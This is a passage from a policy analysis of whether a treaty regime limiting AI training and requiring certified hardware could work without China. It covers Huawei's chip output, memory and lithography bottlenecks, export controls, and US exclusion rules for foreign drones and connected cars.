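Huawei's share of world output is small, but the absolute amount matters more for a safety rule. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, a thousandth of Huawei's 2026 output could, in about two weeks, do the amount of training that their draft treaty bans. So although China is far from matching American computing power, it already makes many more chips than a strict limit on training could allow outside the regime.

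### Training on Chinese chips

A large stock of chips is less dangerous if developers cannot train advanced models on it. Chinese developers have preferred Western chips partly because the software for Chinese ones is "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

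DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in a *Wall Street Journal* report that Hindustan Times carried in November 2026. They said success would show that Chinese chips can handle large-scale training of the most advanced models, but they did not say that DeepSeek had finished. A model trained "mainly" on Huawei hardware might also have used Nvidia chips for the most difficult stages. The food-delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

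Satellite images provide evidence that does not depend on company statements. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses them and other records to estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has computing power equal to 81,000 H100s. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site, but more than enough to train a powerful model if the software works well.

The Chinese government wants to build much more. *China wants to spend nearly $300 billion on a national data center* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a $295 billion plan for a national computing grid that would use mostly Chinese chips. The Horinger site cost about $6.4 billion. At the same cost per unit of computing power, $295 billion would pay for the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s. That is more than four years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate, so the plan is more likely to be limited by chip supply than by money.

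### Where production is still concentrated

Advanced AI chips depend on a few companies at three stages of production. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that supply the processor with data. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced processors and dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory in one unit.

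Lithography is likely to stay concentrated the longest. Export controls keep ASML's best machines out of China, and Epoch does not expect Chinese equivalents until after 2030. Until then, China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, will probably fit about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC.

**Memory** is China's most urgent shortage. The United States banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies had already stockpiled about 13 million stacks. Epoch divides Huawei's expected production of 1.5 million chips in 2026 by the memory they use:

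- 750,000 use a slower type of memory that Chinese factories can supply.
- 510,000 use foreign high-bandwidth memory, either stockpiled or smuggled.
- 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

So a third of this year's chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out before 2027. Even the figure of 240,000 may be too high. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) concludes that no Chinese company can yet make high-bandwidth memory in volume. At CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, only 20 to 30 per cent of the newest high-bandwidth memory parts work, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. Huawei says it designs its own high-bandwidth memory but does not say who makes it. Epoch suspects that the memory in the 950PR is actually the slower type.

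Foreign suppliers could not easily make up the shortfall even if the law allowed it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* reports that all three suppliers are effectively sold out and forecasts that the shortage will continue through 2027. But Chinese production is growing. Epoch estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei's domestic supply in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. After that, the weaker performance of Huawei's chips will limit the company more than the number of chips it can make.

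**Packaging** is probably the least durable of the three bottlenecks. TSMC has no rival of similar size and quality, but Chinese companies have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades. Export controls do not cover many of the tools for stacking one processor on another. Huawei plans to stack processors in its AI chips from 2030 to make up for its less advanced circuits.

Epoch's projections show how much depends on memory:

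| Scenario | Huawei's yearly output, in H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | Under 4% |
| 2028, only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | About 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, plus ten times as much smuggled memory | About 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese memory | 12 to 18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

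The third scenario would require more than $40 billion of smuggled memory, which Epoch considers implausible. The last scenario uses optimistic assumptions about Chinese factories, but under it China's output would rise to as much as 20 times its present level within four years. A regime that relied on China's shortage of chips would therefore have less time than a reader might infer from the small percentages.

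The regime would lose control of two of the three main memory suppliers if South Korea stayed out, and of most advanced chips if Taiwan did. But both countries need foreign machines or components to make these chips, so the other producing countries would have some influence over either one. China is harder to influence because it is building every stage of production at home. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a factory for the most advanced chips is too large and complex to build secretly today, but a state outside the regime would not need to hide one.

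### Do export controls speed up foreign substitutes?

Some analysts think that denying chips to China only makes it develop its own sooner. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) observed that American export controls had coincided with faster Chinese chip production. The IDC data fit this view, since Huawei's shipments nearly doubled in a year while Nvidia's fell by 44 per cent. Chinese developers are also adapting their software to Chinese chips. DeepSeek, for example, adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access. As Chinese developers use Ascend chips more, they will find more faults for Huawei to fix.

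China's own limits on importing Nvidia chips also help Huawei, and would have done so even if Washington had allowed every sale. Mike Kuiken, vice-chair of a US congressional commission on China, told the *Wall Street Journal* that Chinese leaders had already decided not to depend on foreign technology. China's attempt to replace Wi-Fi's security standard in 2003 supports his claim, because it came long before the American chip controls.

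Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, which supports the argument that controls preserve a lead. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Huawei raised the price of its best chip by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than $37,000. Epoch had assumed a price of $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's chip. At the higher price, it does about six times as much. Huawei would not have raised the price so sharply if weak demand were the main limit on its sales.

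Supporters of controls sometimes exaggerate Nvidia's lead over Huawei. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not reach half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch's figures, a thirteenfold increase would equal half of Nvidia's 2026 output, so the claim is implausible even if Nvidia grows quickly. The paper's other main argument is more convincing. The paper calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give the country more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. Each H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so those sales would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's estimated output for the year.

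Much of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of control as one. A ban on finished chips encourages substitution by giving Chinese manufacturers customers, while a ban on lithography machines and memory limits how many chips they can make. So far the limit on production seems to have had the stronger effect, but it may only delay substitution. If Huawei's output of its best chips stalls over the next two years, once the foreign memory runs out, the controls on memory are working. If output keeps growing quickly, Chinese suppliers have caught up sooner than Epoch expects.

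A certified-hardware regime might give China less reason to develop substitutes than an embargo does, because Chinese companies could still buy certified chips. A company that wanted to run ordinary programs would have little reason to pay more for a slower uncertified chip. Buyers who distrusted the checker or wanted to run forbidden programs would still want Chinese chips.

### Chinese chips in third countries

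Uncertified Chinese chips would be a wider problem if countries without chip factories could buy them, but Huawei now has few to spare. Christophe Batiard, its chief technology officer for Europe, told the Czech site Lupa.cz that the company had no current plans to sell its AI chips in Europe and would serve the Chinese market first. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the statement soon after. The US Commerce Department had warned that month that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls, even outside China.

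Huawei's priorities could change once it can meet demand at home. Chinese companies could also build data centres abroad and offer the use of their chips without selling them. China's new export rules would allow for this.

In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of restricted exports. They include 23 AI technologies, such as chip designs and computing clusters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The Brussels Times' *China to heavily restrict AI export* reports that 14 of the 40 would be banned from export and the other 26 would need approval. Companies had to start declaring such exports immediately, although the rules were still a draft. The public consultation closed on 15 November, according to The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry*.

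These limits could help a hardware regime by making it harder for other countries to obtain Chinese chip designs and start their own production. But the list covers designs and know-how, not finished chips. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the commerce ministry's promise of automatic licences for computing centres that Chinese companies build and run overseas. A non-participating state could therefore host a large Chinese data centre without owning any of its chips.

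### Drones, robots and DNA synthesisers

China's position is much stronger in drones than in AI chips. One company, DJI of Shenzhen, is commonly estimated to make at least 70 per cent of the world's consumer and commercial drones. A regime without China would leave out most of the civilian supply from the start. Even if China joined, other countries could quickly replace part of that supply, because small drones are easy to assemble. Ukraine made only a few thousand drones in 2022 but more than 2 million in 2024, many of them with Chinese motors, cameras and batteries.

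Those parts also give China influence over manufacturers elsewhere. China added drone technology to its export-control list in 2020, according to Taipei Times' *China to curb some AI tech exports* (2020). In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which had sold drones to Taiwan. Skydio lost its main battery supplier and had to ration customers to one battery per drone for months. A participating state that required checkers in its own drones might still depend on a non-participating country to build them.

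Production of industrial robots is more widely spread. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counted 542,000 robots installed worldwide in 2024, 295,000 of them in China. Chinese companies supplied 57 per cent of the robots installed in China, or about 168,000, and these alone made up 31 per cent of the world total. Most of the rest came from Japan, Europe and South Korea. An importing country could therefore probably buy certified robots elsewhere even if China refused to make them.

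The market for DNA synthesisers is much smaller, and there seem to be no reliable public figures for each country's share of production. Companies in the United States, France, Britain, Germany, Austria and China make them, and older machines are sold second-hand, sometimes on general auction sites. When a hazard requires only one machine, the number of countries able to make a synthesiser matters more than market shares. That number is clearly larger than the number able to make an advanced AI chip.

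### How the United States excludes foreign drones and cars

The United States has used its rules for radio equipment to exclude new models of foreign-made drones. Nearly every drone has a radio, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise a model before anyone can import or sell it. In December 2025 the FCC stopped authorising new models of foreign-made drones and drone components, such as motors, batteries and flight controllers, on national security grounds. The rule covers every foreign country, not just China.

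In January 2026 the FCC exempted drones on a list approved by the US Defense Department and those with enough American content, initially until the start of 2027. Shops can also still sell models authorised before the ban, and owners can still fly them, which is a much larger gap. The United States had more than 800,000 drone registrations in 2025. If 70 per cent were for Chinese drones, more than half a million Chinese drones remained legal to fly.

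It is too early to tell whether the federal rule has made Americans safer, but an earlier ban in Florida shows that replacing existing drones can be expensive and disruptive. In 2023 the state stopped its public agencies from using Chinese drones. Police and fire departments had to ground working aircraft, and some complained that the approved replacements cost more and broke down more often. The legislature provided $25 million to help pay for replacements. A mandate that covered existing machines would bring similar costs.

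The US Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, issued in January 2025, goes further into the supply chain. In passenger vehicles, it bans certain Chinese and Russian software for communications and automated driving from model year 2027, and communications hardware from model year 2030. Manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control cannot sell new connected cars in the United States without special permission, even if they build them there. The rule does not cover heavy trucks or buses, and some small producers and test vehicles qualify for exemptions. Importers and manufacturers must declare that they comply, so enforcement depends partly on paperwork, as it did under CoCom.

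American tariffs of more than 100 per cent had already kept out nearly all Chinese-brand electric cars, so sales figures cannot show much about the rule's effect. The rule may have had more influence on suppliers, which had to find out who wrote each part of their software.

Both rules exclude devices because of who made them, or where. Even a Chinese drone with a perfect checker could not get a new authorisation, so its maker has no reason to add the checker. Requiring a checker for market access would reward foreign makers that complied, but inspectors would have to decide whether they could trust a Chinese-made checker. Neither approach removes old equipment quickly. The average car on American roads is more than 12 years old, so Chinese communications hardware in cars sold just before the 2030 model year could still be in use in the 2040s.
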